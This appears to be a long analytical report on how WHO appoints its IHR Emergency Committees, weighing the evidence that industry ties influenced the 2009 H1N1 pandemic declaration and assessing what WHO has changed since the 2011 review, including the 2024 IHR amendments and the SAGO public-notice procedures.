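Its explanation was that WHO had applied a practice made for short consultations to a committee that served for many months. When a group meets for a day, the public can learn the members' names at about the same time as their advice. There is little time for lobbying or for suspicion to build up. But the Emergency Committee advised WHO repeatedly, and WHO acted on its advice while nearly all the members were still anonymous. The public had to wait fourteen months to learn who had supported the move to Phase 6.

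The policy also became harder to abandon as criticism grew because, as the Review Committee acknowledged, WHO would have been reluctant to appear to give in to its critics. Another weakness was that the Emergency Committee's members had some influence over how long they stayed anonymous, since WHO would publish their names only when the emergency ended and they advised on when that should be. There is no evidence that this affected their advice, but a fixed publication date would have avoided the problem.

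The Review Committee did not ask for the meetings to be public. It accepted that the Director-General needs candid advice, which experts give more freely in private. A member who suspects that a government is playing down its outbreak may hesitate to say so in public. But the Review Committee thought that private deliberation made it more important to be open about how WHO appoints its experts. Outsiders who cannot hear the discussion have to judge the advice partly by who gave it.

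The Review Committee took much the same approach in its own work. It heard witnesses in sessions open to the media, deliberated in private, and included its members' biographies and declarations of interests in its report.

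## Did industry ties influence the pandemic declaration?

Years before 2009, some European governments had signed dormant or "sleeping" contracts to buy vaccine from drug companies if WHO declared an influenza pandemic. WHO declared the pandemic on 11 June 2009 by announcing Phase 6, on the Emergency Committee's advice. Critics alleged that committee members with ties to vaccine makers had pressed for Phase 6 so that the companies could sell their vaccine.

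WHO's August 2010 list confirmed that some members had industry ties. The charge of industry influence also requires that those members moved the committee towards a declaration it would not otherwise have supported, and that the declaration led governments to buy vaccine they would not otherwise have bought. The public record contains little evidence for either claim, but it does not rule them out.

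### Wodarg's motion and Flynn's report

In December 2009, Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist and outgoing member of PACE, tabled a motion called "Faked pandemics – A threat for health". PACE's health committee assigned the inquiry to Paul Flynn. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) was more cautious than Wodarg. He wrote of "possible" influence by drug companies and did not claim to have shown that they had swayed WHO.

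The inquiry held two public hearings. At the first, on 26 January 2010, Wodarg argued that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had lowered the threshold for one. Keiji Fukuda, WHO's special adviser on pandemic influenza, said at the same hearing that the industry had not improperly influenced WHO's policies. Flynn visited WHO's headquarters in April, and WHO answered his questions in writing. On 4 June, his committee heard from Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, which had just published its investigation, before adopting his report.

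Much of Flynn's evidence was about money. Governments had signed some of the dormant contracts in 2006 and 2007, after a scare over bird flu. When the pandemic came, some companies urged governments to activate the contracts quickly, on a "first come – first served" basis, and tried to make governments liable for side effects. The vaccine cost up to two or three times as much as seasonal vaccine. Flynn cited JP Morgan's estimate that manufacturers would make $7–10 billion in profit from H1N1 vaccine sales in 2009. He also cited Sanofi-Aventis's net profit of €7.8 billion, up 11 per cent, though that figure was for the whole company.

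He contrasted these sums with the pandemic's severity, which turned out milder than many had feared. By his account, the British government had announced that it expected about 65,000 deaths, but the country had recorded 360 by January 2010. France ordered 94 million doses, cancelled 50 million of them, and had vaccinated 5.7 million people by March 2010. Poland did not buy large quantities. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, told the second hearing that the companies would sell only to governments, which would have had to take full responsibility for side effects.

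These figures are good evidence that some governments bought far more vaccine than they used, but much weaker evidence of why WHO declared a pandemic. A government that feared a severe pandemic could overspend even if all its advisers were independent, and a company could profit from a declaration it had not influenced.

The biggest gap in Flynn's inquiry was the lack of information about the Emergency Committee. WHO would not give him the members' names or their declarations of interests, so he could not say which members had industry ties or what they had argued in the meetings. He acknowledged that research on the question depended "entirely on the results of investigative journalism", and the BMJ's journalists had confirmed only three names.

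Flynn seems to have believed more than he could prove. He and Godlee presented their findings together in Paris. According to Butler, Flynn afterwards wrote on his blog that they had "just avoided saying it was the Pharmas that did it".

### What PACE demanded

On 24 June 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) adopted Resolution 1749, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), which keeps most of Flynn's draft. PACE was cautious about whether the drug industry had influenced the declaration. It said that a lack of transparency had "generated concerns about the possible influence" of the industry, which criticizes WHO for giving people grounds for suspicion. PACE was more definite that WHO had vastly overestimated the seriousness of the pandemic, and it "seriously" regretted WHO's refusal to publish the names and declarations.

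PACE had no authority over WHO, so it could only ask for changes. It wanted health authorities to publish experts' declarations of interests "without exception" and to exclude everyone with a conflict of interest from "sensitive decision-making processes". It also wanted them to hear experts with contrary views, and to make outside organisations disclose their links to leading experts. It asked member states to consider a public fund for independent research, drug trials and expert advice, possibly financed by a compulsory contribution from the drug industry.

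The effect of PACE's demand for exclusion depends heavily on what counts as a conflict of interest, which PACE did not define. If company funding of a public laboratory counts, the rule would have kept four of the 2009 committee's five influenza specialists out of the discussion of Phase 6. The fund is the more interesting proposal because it addresses why so many experts have ties. Companies would still pay, but they could no longer choose which scientists received the money or withdraw it from someone whose findings they disliked. The fund would take years to have much effect, though, and scientists would still need the companies' data.

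### What the Review Committee found

In its report, which WHO published in May 2011, the Review Committee wrote that it had found no evidence that companies had swayed, or tried to sway, the advice WHO received or the decisions it made. The committee added that, as far as it could tell, no critic had produced direct evidence of such influence.

They had seen much more than Flynn had. WHO gave them "unfettered access to internal documents", and they signed non-disclosure agreements to read confidential legal papers. They questioned representatives of Roche, Novartis, GlaxoSmithKline and Sanofi Pasteur. They also heard from WHO's critics, including Flynn, Godlee and Tom Jefferson, a researcher with the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence. Before their last meeting, they released their draft conclusions for comment.

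Even so, the reviewers depended on what people chose to tell them. The IHR give a review committee no power to compel testimony or search a company's files, and an executive who had put pressure on an adviser would be unlikely to volunteer that. The reviewers thanked three members of the Emergency Committee for giving interviews: John Mackenzie, Anthony Evans and Claude Thibeault. None of the four members with drug-industry ties is on that list. Some of the four may have answered the reviewers' email survey, but the report does not identify most of the members who did. The reviewers may therefore never have heard directly from some of the people under most suspicion.

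The Review Committee also attributed WHO's behaviour to the "core public-health ethos" of preventing disease and saving lives, which it thought critics had ignored. This ethos leads officials to act early when they are unsure how bad a threat will be. Fukuda had made a similar point to Flynn, saying he would rather see a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine than a severe one with too little. This would also explain why many officials and scientists with no ties to any drug company favoured strong action. Ties could still have made some experts a little more inclined to act.

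### Orders placed before the declaration

Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter wrote in the BMJ that declaring the pandemic "triggered the contracts". Butler called this false. The United Kingdom, France, Belgium, Finland, Canada, the Netherlands and Switzerland had placed large orders weeks before the declaration on 11 June. The United States had ordered $649 million of antigen, the active ingredient of a vaccine, and $283 million of adjuvant, which strengthens the body's response to the vaccine. Cohen and Carter agreed when Butler put this timeline to them, replying, "You are absolutely right."

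The table combines the dates that Butler gave with those in the Review Committee's report.

| Date in 2009 | Declarations | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Chan declares a PHEIC and stays at Phase 3 | |
| 27 April | WHO moves to Phase 4 | The Emergency Committee advises WHO to help develop a vaccine |
| 29 April | WHO moves to Phase 5 | Chan discusses production capacity with vaccine makers |
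| 19 May | | Chan and the UN Secretary-General ask vaccine makers to ensure fair access for developing countries |
| 22 May | | The United States orders antigen and adjuvant worth $932 million |
| 11 June | WHO moves to Phase 6 | |
| Late September | | China, Hungary and Australia begin vaccinating |

Butler went too far in concluding that the Emergency Committee could not have influenced these early orders "in any way". By the end of April the committee had advised Chan that a PHEIC existed and that WHO should move to Phase 4, and governments that ordered vaccine in May had surely noticed both. The committee had also advised WHO to help develop a vaccine against the new virus, so Neil Ferguson's recollection that it never gave advice on vaccines was not quite right, although this advice did not cover how much anyone should buy. The manufacturers and their largest customers decided whether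 to produce a pandemic vaccine, a decision outside the committee's terms of reference.

Some dormant contracts probably depended on Phase 6, as the Review Committee accepted. Flynn gave no total for them, so it is hard to know how much of the industry's income was at stake on 11 June. But several of the largest customers, including the United States and France, had already committed to buying vaccine, so companies did not need influence on the Emergency Committee to sell to them.

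### A slow move to Phase 6

The timing of the declaration also fits poorly with the theory. Under WHO's guidance, Phase 6 required sustained outbreaks in the general community in at least two countries in one WHO region and at least one country in another. By 9 June 2009, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. Some of those countries probably had cases only in travellers, which did not count, so it is difficult to say exactly when the virus met the requirement. The Review Committee judged that WHO had waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable.

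Some of the members who answered the reviewers' survey thought WHO took too long to declare the pandemic, and none thought it acted too soon. If members with industry ties were pushing for a quick declaration, they had little success for several weeks.

The outside pressure we have evidence of came from governments that wanted WHO to wait. Mackenzie had described the pleas for delay at the World Health Assembly in May. Flynn himself reported that China, Britain, Japan and about a dozen other countries had urged WHO to be very cautious about declaring a pandemic. He used this to argue that governments should have more say in future, but it counts against the suspicion that WHO rushed to please drug companies. Britain was one of the countries that had already ordered vaccine, and it still urged caution, so a government that wanted vaccine did not necessarily want a pandemic declared.

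A committee with no industry ties would very probably have given the same advice on 11 June. The members were unanimous, and nine of the fourteen had declared no relevant interests. Those nine may have deferred to the influenza specialists, most of whom did have ties, and this is hard to check because the committee deliberated in private. But the criteria for Phase 6 were mainly about where the virus was spreading, which left the specialists little room to slant their advice.

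The committee also advised WHO to describe the pandemic as "moderate". Chan did so that evening, and said the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully. An adviser who wanted to frighten governments into buying vaccine would presumably have preferred a stronger word. But WHO had not defined "moderate", and officials consulted a few days earlier had been uneasy about calling the pandemic "mild".

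A simpler explanation for the wasted vaccine is that the dormant contracts had a badly chosen trigger. Governments and companies had tied them to how far a virus had spread, but a buyer also needs to know how dangerous it is. Klaus Stöhr, who ran pandemic preparedness at WHO until 2007, said that the planning he worked on had always assumed a severe event. By moving to Phase 6, WHO told governments to start their plans "whether they thought it was urgent or not". A mild virus that spread widely could therefore trigger purchases meant for a severe pandemic, even if no one on the committee behaved improperly.

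### The altered web page

Suspicion about the threshold for a pandemic grew partly from a change to WHO's website. On 4 May 2009, a WHO web page described influenza pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed those words later that day without noting the change. The next day it added a statement that pandemics could be mild or severe.

WHO explained that its web manager had found the page using "pandemic" and "H5N1 pandemic" interchangeably, and the Review Committee accepted this. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about 60 per cent of those with confirmed infections. A description based on H5N1 would certainly have been misleading about the new virus. But correcting the page without announcing it in the middle of an emergency was bound to look bad, and Flynn called the timing "highly inappropriate". A WHO spokeswoman made things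 worse by saying that the old definition had been an error, while WHO maintained that it had never changed the definition.

The web page did not set the rules for declaring a pandemic. Those were in WHO's preparedness plans, of which there had been three:

- In the 1999 plan, WHO said it would declare a pandemic when a new virus had caused outbreaks in several countries and serious illness and death were likely "in at least one segment of the population".
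- In the 2005 plan, Phase 6 meant increased and sustained transmission in the general population. Severity was one of several factors WHO might consider when choosing between Phases 3, 4 and 5.
- In the 2009 plan, WHO based Phase 6 on geographical spread and treated severity as a separate matter, which it would assess as early as possible.

WHO posted the 2009 plan on 25 April, the day Chan declared the PHEIC. The timing was unfortunate but appears to be a coincidence. WHO had started the revision in November 2007 and put a draft online in October 2008, receiving more than 600 public comments. WHO told Butler that it had finished the changes in February 2009, before it knew of the new virus.

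The Review Committee concluded that WHO could reasonably say it had not changed the definition. It also acknowledged that the earlier plans had mentioned severity, and that only the 2009 plan had clearly separated how severe a pandemic is from whether one exists. Readers therefore had some reason to think something had changed.

The change in definition probably made no difference to the declaration, which is what matters for the charge of industry influence. Under the 2005 plan, sustained transmission in the general population was already enough for Phase 6. The virus arguably met even the 1999 test. Doctors in Mexico studied 899 patients in hospital between late March and 1 June 2009 and found that the virus disproportionately affected young people. Of these patients, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of the 58 died. Wodarg's claim that WHO needed a new definition to declare a pandemic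 is therefore hard to defend.

A critic could still ask whether experts with company ties shaped the revision of the criteria between 2007 and 2009. That would be a better question than whether they influenced the declaration on 11 June, because experts have more freedom when writing criteria than when applying them. Flynn raised doubts about who had benefited from the change but produced no evidence that the industry had caused it.

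### Three officers and Phase 5

WHO's weakest decision procedurally was the move from Phase 4 to Phase 5, which Chan discussed with only three of the committee's officers. On 29 April 2009, with 148 confirmed cases in nine countries, the four agreed that the world had technically already reached Phase 5, because the virus was spreading between people in two countries of the same region. They also agreed to inform the rest of the committee before any announcement.

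The move to Phase 5 was a poor opportunity for anyone who wanted to help the industry, even though three people are easier to sway than fourteen and Chan was also talking to vaccine makers that day. The dormant contracts depended on Phase 6, and the criterion for Phase 5 was again where the virus was spreading. WHO began sending out its emergency stock of the antiviral oseltamivir after the move, but Roche had donated those supplies years earlier. The main harm to WHO was that it could no longer say the whole committee had discussed every step.

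### Was the review independent?

Because so much depends on the Review Committee's account, its independence matters. Chan had proposed the review, and a WHO secretariat supported it. The BMJ had complained that 13 of the committee's original 29 members were on the IHR Expert Roster, but this overlap followed from the rules. WHO explained in its answers to Flynn that it selects such committees from its own expert panels. Being on a long list of possible advisers is weak evidence of loyalty to WHO, but it means that WHO chose its reviewers from among people it already knew.

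The resignations of Mackenzie and Evans removed the most obvious conflict of interest. Ziad Memish and Babatunde Osotimehin also resigned. The 25 remaining members had less obvious conflicts. Martin Cetron worked at the CDC, as did Nancy Cox of the Emergency Committee. Nobuhiko Okabe worked at the same Japanese institute as Masato Tashiro. Patricia Troop was a former chief executive of Britain's Health Protection Agency, the parent employer of John Wood and Maria Zambon.

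There is no sign that any of the three protected a colleague, but they would have found it uncomfortable to conclude that a drug company had swayed someone from their own institution. Many of the other reviewers were senior officials in health ministries and national institutes, and would naturally have sympathised with people who had to make quick decisions about an unknown virus.

There are also good reasons to trust the review. Flynn had welcomed the choice of Harvey Fineberg as chair because Fineberg had co-written a 1978 study of an earlier swine flu scare in the United States. In it he warned that expert panels tend towards "group think" and recommended that competent outsiders check their reasoning. His committee was also probably harsher on WHO than a panel that wanted to protect it would have been. It criticised WHO for its secrecy, its handling of conflicts of interest, the Phase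 5 teleconference, the altered web page and its reluctance to admit mistakes.

These criticisms were all about procedure, however, and outsiders could check most of them against public facts. The finding about commercial influence rests on interviews and internal documents that the public has not seen in full, so readers have to take more of it on trust.

### Academics in the British press

Another approach is to compare how alarmed experts with and without industry ties sounded. Mandeville and colleagues (2013) did this for British newspapers in *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting* (*Journal of Epidemiology and Community Health*). They collected articles from the early stages of the pandemic and noted whom the journalists quoted. When an academic assessed the risk from H1N1, the researchers compared the assessment with official estimates. They also noted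 whether academics promoted or rejected antiviral drugs and the vaccine, and searched separately for each academic's competing interests.

Only health ministers were quoted more often than academics. Where an academic and officials both assessed the risk, the academic's assessment was higher about half the time. The odds of a higher assessment were 5.8 times as great for academics with competing interests as for those without. Odds are not the same as probabilities. In an invented example, if one in three academics without competing interests gave a higher assessment than officials did, an odds ratio of 5.8 would mean that about three in four academics with them did so.

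The study also found that half of the academics who commented on antivirals or the vaccine had competing interests. The odds of having such interests were 8.4 times as high for academics who promoted antivirals as for those who did not mention them.

These differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the study cannot show that the ties caused the alarm. Influenza specialists are more likely than other academics to work with drug companies, and they may also worry more about influenza because they know what it did in 1918. Companies may seek out scientists who already think their products are valuable. Journalists may prefer to quote specialists with frightening estimates. The official estimates were only a benchmark, so an academic who gave a higher one was not necessarily wrong at the time.

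The study was about newspapers, whereas the Emergency Committee's members were applying set criteria in private, so it doesn't show whether bias affected the advice on Phase 6. It is still a reason to take the possibility of bias seriously in an emergency, especially when experts have to estimate a risk from little data.

### Why the charge was hard to refute

WHO had a fairly strong case but was slow to make it. Criticism of its pandemic response began to appear in the media in July 2009. WHO's first answer to the claim that it was hurrying towards Phase 6 for the industry's benefit came on 3 December, in a note on its website about its safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Review Committee called WHO's response to unfounded allegations "passive and slow".

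When WHO did reply, it could only ask people to trust its safeguards, because without the members' names nobody outside WHO could check whether they had worked. WHO published the names almost seven weeks after PACE voted on its resolution. The list showed that several members did have ties to vaccine makers, which confirmed part of the charge at a time when WHO needed people to disbelieve the rest.

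No later inquiry could fully make up for this. Documents can show when governments ordered vaccine and when the virus reached a new region. They are much less likely to record a private conversation, and they can't show whether consulting work made a scientist slightly more inclined to expect the worst, which even the scientist may not know.

Earlier disclosure would have improved WHO's reputation and given it better evidence against the accusations of industry influence. If the members with the most relevant ties had then stayed out of the Phase 6 discussion, the others would very probably have given Chan the same advice, and WHO could have cited their advice in its defence.

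## What did the 2011 review recommend, and what has WHO changed?

The Review Committee wanted WHO to name an Emergency Committee's members before anyone had reason to complain about them. In Recommendation 6 of its report, which WHO sent to member states in May 2011, the Review Committee set out how WHO should appoint and run these committees and gave it a year to make the changes. Fifteen years later, WHO publishes members' names while they are serving, and the IHR now require it to tell states who they are. WHO has done much less to publish members' interests or let the public object to them.

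### What Recommendation 6 asked for

The reviewers wanted WHO to publish each member's identity and "relevant background, experience and relationships" when it proposed to appoint them. Every member would then serve a probationary period, during which the public could comment. For example, a virologist needed at the start of an outbreak would begin advising at once, and WHO would publish her grants from companies the same day. Anyone who knew of a tie she had left out could report it over the following weeks, and WHO could then keep her, limit her role or replace her.

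Probation allowed WHO to act quickly and still hear objections. The reviewers had praised WHO for convening the 2009 committee within 48 hours and evidently did not want to lose that speed. They did not say how long the probation should last.

The reviewers also asked for clear standards on when a conflict of interest disqualifies someone, and clear procedures for exceptions "to obtain necessary expertise or balance". Allowing exceptions was realistic, since a strict rule would have removed most of the 2009 committee's influenza specialists. The reviewers presumably wanted WHO to set out the grounds for exceptions because those that nobody has to explain can easily become normal practice.

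The remaining parts dealt with other faults in the 2009 response. The review recommended that WHO invite all members to all major deliberations, so that no Director-General would again discuss a step like Phase 5 with only three of them. It also recommended that WHO appoint people with a wider range of skills, and that it have a designated ethics officer as part of a "more proactive and rigorous" approach to conflicts of interest.

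### What WHO has done about each part

| Part of Recommendation 6 | What WHO does now | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish names at proposed appointment | Publishes names, but gives no notice before appointment | Partly adopted |
| Publish background and relationships | Publishes job titles; the 2024 mpox list has no biographies or interests | Partly adopted |
| Take public comment during probation | Takes comments on some other advisory groups | Apparently not adopted |
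| Set clear standards for disqualification and exceptions | Staff judge each declared interest | Unclear |
| Invite all members to major deliberations | The IHR still let the Director-General select who attends | Unclear |
| Widen the range of expertise | Appoints from more fields, often as advisers | Partly adopted |
| Appoint an ethics officer | Lists ethics among its public policies | Unclear |

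WHO's handling of declared interests has become more regular. Dolea (2023), in *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, noted that WHO's IHR secretariat assesses conflicts of interest for each committee meeting. This answers part of the reviewers' complaint that WHO had been slow in 2009. Repeating the assessment matters most for long-running committees. The polio committee had met 35 times by May 2023, nine years after it began, and a member could easily have taken on a new consultancy in that time.

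A regular check still needs a standard. WHO staff judge each case. To know what standard they apply, outsiders would need to see examples of people WHO had excluded and exceptions it had made. WHO could publish these without naming anyone.

The wording of the IHR does not prevent a repeat of the Phase 5 call. Under Article 49, the Director-General convenes a meeting by "selecting a number of experts" whose fields suit the event, and states did not change that paragraph when they amended the IHR in 2024. A future Director-General could probably consult a few members and call it a meeting, since the article also allows teleconferences and electronic communications. There is less excuse for this than in 2009, because the committees have met by video since the COVID-19 pandemic and inviting every member takes little effort.

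Whether WHO has acted on the call for an ethics officer is the hardest part to judge from outside. The reviewers seem to have wanted a particular official to be responsible for conflicts of interest among Emergency Committee members. WHO's website has an ethics section and a link for reporting misconduct, but most large organisations have these, so they are weak evidence that such an official exists.

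### The 2024 amendments

For most of this period, WHO published the members' names as a matter of policy. Before the 2024 amendments, Article 49 required the Director-General to send states "the views" of the committee, along with any declaration and temporary recommendations. It did not mention the members' names, so WHO probably acted lawfully when it kept them secret in 2009.

States changed this on 1 June 2024. Under the amended Article 49, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the Director-General must now communicate the committee's "composition and views". The amendments came into force in September 2025. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) describes them as strengthening national capacities, and the change to Article 49 is a very small part of them.

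The duty to name members still makes a difference, because a Director-General who kept them anonymous through a long emergency would now be breaking a binding agreement. But Article 49 sets no deadline for publishing the names and requires the Director-General only to inform the public "subsequently". It also does not require WHO to publish anyone's interests, which the 2011 reviewers had wanted alongside the names.

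There may be another gap when the Director-General decides against declaring an emergency. Article 49 links disclosure of the committee's composition to announcements of a declaration, its ending or temporary recommendations. Read literally, it might not require disclosure when there is nothing to announce. By July 2023, WHO had convened committees for ten events and declared a PHEIC for seven. The other three were Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), yellow fever and an Ebola outbreak in the Congolese province of Equateur. People may suspect outside influence after a decision not to declare an emergency, as they did after the 2009 declaration. A government worried about tourism, for example, would probably prefer that WHO declare nothing.

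States also added a paragraph to Article 48 that makes the Emergency Committee an expert committee under WHO's general regulations on advisory panels. Dolea's account shows that WHO was already running the committees this way in 2023. The amendment made this practice a rule, which gives members' promises of independence a firmer legal basis.

The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* (2024), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes Article 49 as also requiring the Director-General to share the evidence for declaring and ending a PHEIC. That reading seems too broad, since the words "including the supporting evidence" come directly after "temporary recommendations". The Director-General could still choose to share the evidence for those decisions.

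### Who has sat on the later committees

WHO's website has a page for each of the eleven committees WHO convened between 2009 and 2024. The page for the 2024 mpox committee, for example, lists 16 members and one adviser with their job titles, but not their biographies, their interests or the date WHO posted the names.

Some of the job titles are informative. Othoman Mellouk leads work on access to medicines at the International Treatment Preparedness Coalition, so readers can guess what he might think about vaccine patents. The adviser, Nicaise Ndembi, is a senior official of the International Vaccine Institute, and Jean-Marie Okwo-Bele once ran WHO's vaccines department. But readers can't tell from the title "Professor of Virology" who pays for the professor's laboratory.

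The absence of declared interests from the 2024 list is also ambiguous. WHO's policy is to publish interests it judges to be potential conflicts, so the absence could mean either that it found none or that it had not posted them. The August 2010 list was clearer because readers could tell which experts had declared nothing relevant. WHO named the 2024 members much sooner than it named the 2009 members, but readers learn less about the members' ties from the 2024 list than from the 2010 one.

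WHO's committees have become broader. The 2009 committee had one adviser, while Dolea's list shows 18 members and 12 advisers for COVID-19, and 16 members and eight advisers for mpox in 2022. One of the COVID-19 advisers was Dirk Glaesser, whom the 2011 reviewers had interviewed as an official of the UN's tourism organisation. WHO seems to have added much of the extra range through advisers, who don't have to come from its lists of experts. The 2024 mpox committee had virologists, clinicians and a former head of food safety, but nobody whose job title mentioned risk communication, veterinary science or systematic reviews, all of which the reviewers had suggested for influenza. Some members may well have had these skills anyway, since job titles are a poor guide to what people know.

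Many members serve on more than one committee. Nine of the 16 members of the 2024 mpox committee had also sat on the 2022 one. Four of the polio committee's 11 members also served on the COVID-19 committee, including John Mackenzie, who chaired the 2009 committee. He had called anonymity essential, but later served on two committees whose members WHO named. WHO has evidently still been able to recruit experts without promising them anonymity, though one man's willingness doesn't prove that publicity is harmless.

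The committee on the 2026 Ebola epidemic was the first WHO set up after the amendments came into force. The day after its first meeting, the Director-General introduced its chair at a press briefing that WHO later published. No other member appears in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), a statement issued on 22 May, although WHO has a separate web page for the committee. The committee met again on 18 August, and WHO published a report of that meeting ten days later. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the committee met for a third time on 17 November, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported 11,613 confirmed cases. Because the epidemic is so large, the committee may keep advising WHO for a long time, as the 2009 committee did.

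### Public notice for other advisory groups

For several of its other advisory groups, WHO publishes the names of the people it proposes to appoint and gives the public two weeks to comment, which is close to what the 2011 reviewers wanted. WHO (2024), for example, announced the proposed members of its advisory group on antimicrobial resistance on 22 April and took comments until 6 May.

The best-known case is the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). WHO set it up in 2021 to advise on how new diseases emerge, including the origin of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. China and several Western governments were arguing bitterly about the virus's origin, so the choice of experts was bound to attract attention.

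WHO reopened applications twice. The first time was for three days in September 2021, when WHO's *Re-opening -- call for experts* particularly encouraged women and people from Africa and South-East Asia to apply. On 13 October WHO (2021) proposed 26 members and opened the two-week consultation. After it ended, WHO reopened applications for another three days to find more experts in social science, anthropology, ethics, political science, biosafety and biosecurity, the South China Morning Post reported. The original call had asked for people in ethics and social sciences, so the proposed list had left out some of the skills WHO had requested.

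WHO may have noticed this gap without the public's help, but the timing suggests that publishing a provisional list can broaden a group's expertise as well as reveal conflicts of interest. Adding ethicists would have been more awkward if WHO had already announced the 26 as final appointments.

The list also raised a question about experts judging their own work. According to *WHO panel on origins of new pathogens includes Wuhan probe members* (2021), the proposed members included Marion Koopmans, Thea Fischer, Hung Nguyen and Yang Yungui, who had all taken part in the joint mission to Wuhan earlier that year. One of SAGO's tasks was to advise on the studies outlined in the mission's report, so the four would help decide what to do about their own findings. They also knew the evidence from Wuhan better than almost anyone else. Mackenzie was in a similar position on the Review Committee, though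 he would have been judging whether past advice was sound, while SAGO was mainly planning further research. It seems reasonable for a group like SAGO to include some of the original investigators, as long as it also includes others who can challenge them.

Koopmans was also a member of the COVID-19 Emergency Committee. WHO consulted the public about her suitability for SAGO, whose research would take years, but apparently not about her suitability for the Emergency Committee, which advised on whether COVID-19 was an international emergency.

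WHO repeated the exercise for SAGO's second term. It called for applications on 30 July 2025 and published 24 proposed names on 27 April 2026, with comments due by 11 May. *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026) gives each person's post and usually the country they came from. Fischer was on the list again. The instructions for sending comments mention "the two new individuals", although all 24 were open to comment. This phrase was probably left over from an earlier notice, so WHO may not have checked the text carefully.

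WHO said the notice was meant to improve how it manages conflicts of interest, but the notice did not list the candidates' interests. A reader who wanted to object had to know about a tie already or go looking for one. The procedure therefore mainly helps WHO collect tips, which is still useful because a former colleague might know about a consultancy that the expert left off the form.

WHO treats the comments as confidential. It may discuss them with the expert without revealing who sent them, and it decides "in its sole discretion" what to do. Confidentiality protects a junior scientist who reports a powerful professor. It also lets a government quietly object to an expert who has criticised it, and outsiders could not tell whether WHO had given in. WHO could reduce this problem without exposing the people who wrote in by publishing the number of comments, the general reasons for them and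 the number of candidates it dropped.

### Could a committee formed in two days have public notice?

The SAGO procedure is far too slow to copy directly. Nine months passed between the call for applications in 2025 and the proposed list. Most of that time was spent choosing people, and an Emergency Committee already has a roster to draw on, so the main difficulty is the two weeks allowed for comments.

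The table shows what would have happened if WHO had published the names on the day of each committee's first meeting and taken comments for two weeks. For 2009, it includes the Phase 6 announcement as well as the PHEIC.

| Event | First meeting | Comments would have closed | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 9 May | PHEIC on 25 April, Phase 6 on 11 June |
| COVID-19 | 22 January 2020 | 5 February | PHEIC on 30 January |
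| Mpox | 23 June 2022 | 7 July | PHEIC on 23 July |
| Mpox | 14 August 2024 | 28 August | PHEIC on 14 August, recommendations on 19 August |
| Ebola | 19 May 2026 | 2 June | PHEIC on 17 May, recommendations on 22 May |

In four of the five cases, WHO would have declared the emergency before the comments were in. It could not have justified waiting for them. In 2020, waiting would have delayed the COVID-19 declaration by at least six days while the virus was reaching new countries.

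But most of these committees kept advising WHO for months or years, so the comments would have arrived in time for much of that work. In 2009, WHO would have had them nearly five weeks before it announced Phase 6, the decision that critics later attacked. In 2026, it would have had them eleven weeks before the Ebola committee's second meeting. This is a good argument for the probationary period the 2011 reviewers proposed, although such a period would do little for a very short committee, such as the one on the 2018 Ebola outbreak in Equateur, for which Dolea gives a single date.

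WHO declared the 2026 Ebola emergency before the committee met, and that order makes it easier to fit in public notice. Under Article 12, if the affected state agrees that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks the committee for its views on temporary recommendations. Checking the members more carefully need not delay the declaration, but it could still delay the recommendations, which states also need quickly. In 2026 WHO issued them five days after the declaration.

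WHO could also do much of this checking before an outbreak by publishing the interests of everyone on the IHR Expert Roster and taking comments when it appoints or reappoints them, which happens at least every four years. The overlap between the two mpox committees suggests that WHO can often predict whom it will call. It would still need a quick second check once an outbreak began, because a general review of a virologist's funding might miss a small grant from the one company developing a vaccine for the new virus.

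Publishing experts' interests along with their names should take almost no extra time. WHO staff already have the experts' forms by the first meeting. They would need to write a short summary and get the expert's consent. WHO could ask for that consent when experts join the roster, though some might then refuse to join. WHO published such summaries for its vaccine advisers during the 2009 pandemic, so it already knows how to do this in an emergency.

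Public comment also has drawbacks. If WHO removed a member after two weeks, people would ask whether the advice she had already helped to give was still sound. Companies or governments could organise complaints against experts they disliked, and WHO staff would have to sort through them while managing an outbreak. These are good reasons to ask the public only for evidence about conflicts of interest and to leave the decision to WHO, but much weaker reasons for not publishing the interests at all.

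### What the 2021 review added

COVID-19 changed what people criticised about the committee. When it first met, on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members disagreed about whether the outbreak was a PHEIC, and WHO declared one a week later. A new Review Committee examined how the IHR had worked during the pandemic, and Dolea listed its recommendations on the Emergency Committee and WHO's response to them. The reviewers wanted to know how the committee reached its advice and what evidence it had used, and none of the recommendations Dolea listed concerned conflicts of interest.

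The 2011 review recommended that members have enough time to deliberate and that they should not have to reach a consensus. The committee's report should record any differing views. Dolea noted that WHO now records them "without attribution". WHO made such a disagreement public in 2022, when the mpox committee was divided.

The reviewers also wanted a standard template for the statements WHO issues after each meeting. Each statement would cover the information given to the committee, the committee's deliberations, the reasons for its advice, any disagreement, and the Director-General's own reasons for declaring or not declaring an emergency. A reader who sees only the committee's reasoning may not learn why the Director-General accepted or rejected its advice.

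WHO told states that its statements now follow a single template. The one it issued after the first Ebola meeting in 2026 falls well short of what the reviewers described. It covers the committee's views in two sentences, then gives a long list of recommendations. The members agreed that there was a PHEIC but no pandemic emergency, and they thought the operating conditions were among the most challenging possible. The statement contains nothing about the discussion or whether anyone disagreed. WHO's report on the second meeting, in August, opened with a statement by the committee itself, as WHO explained when it sent the report out. That is a better way to show readers what the members thought.

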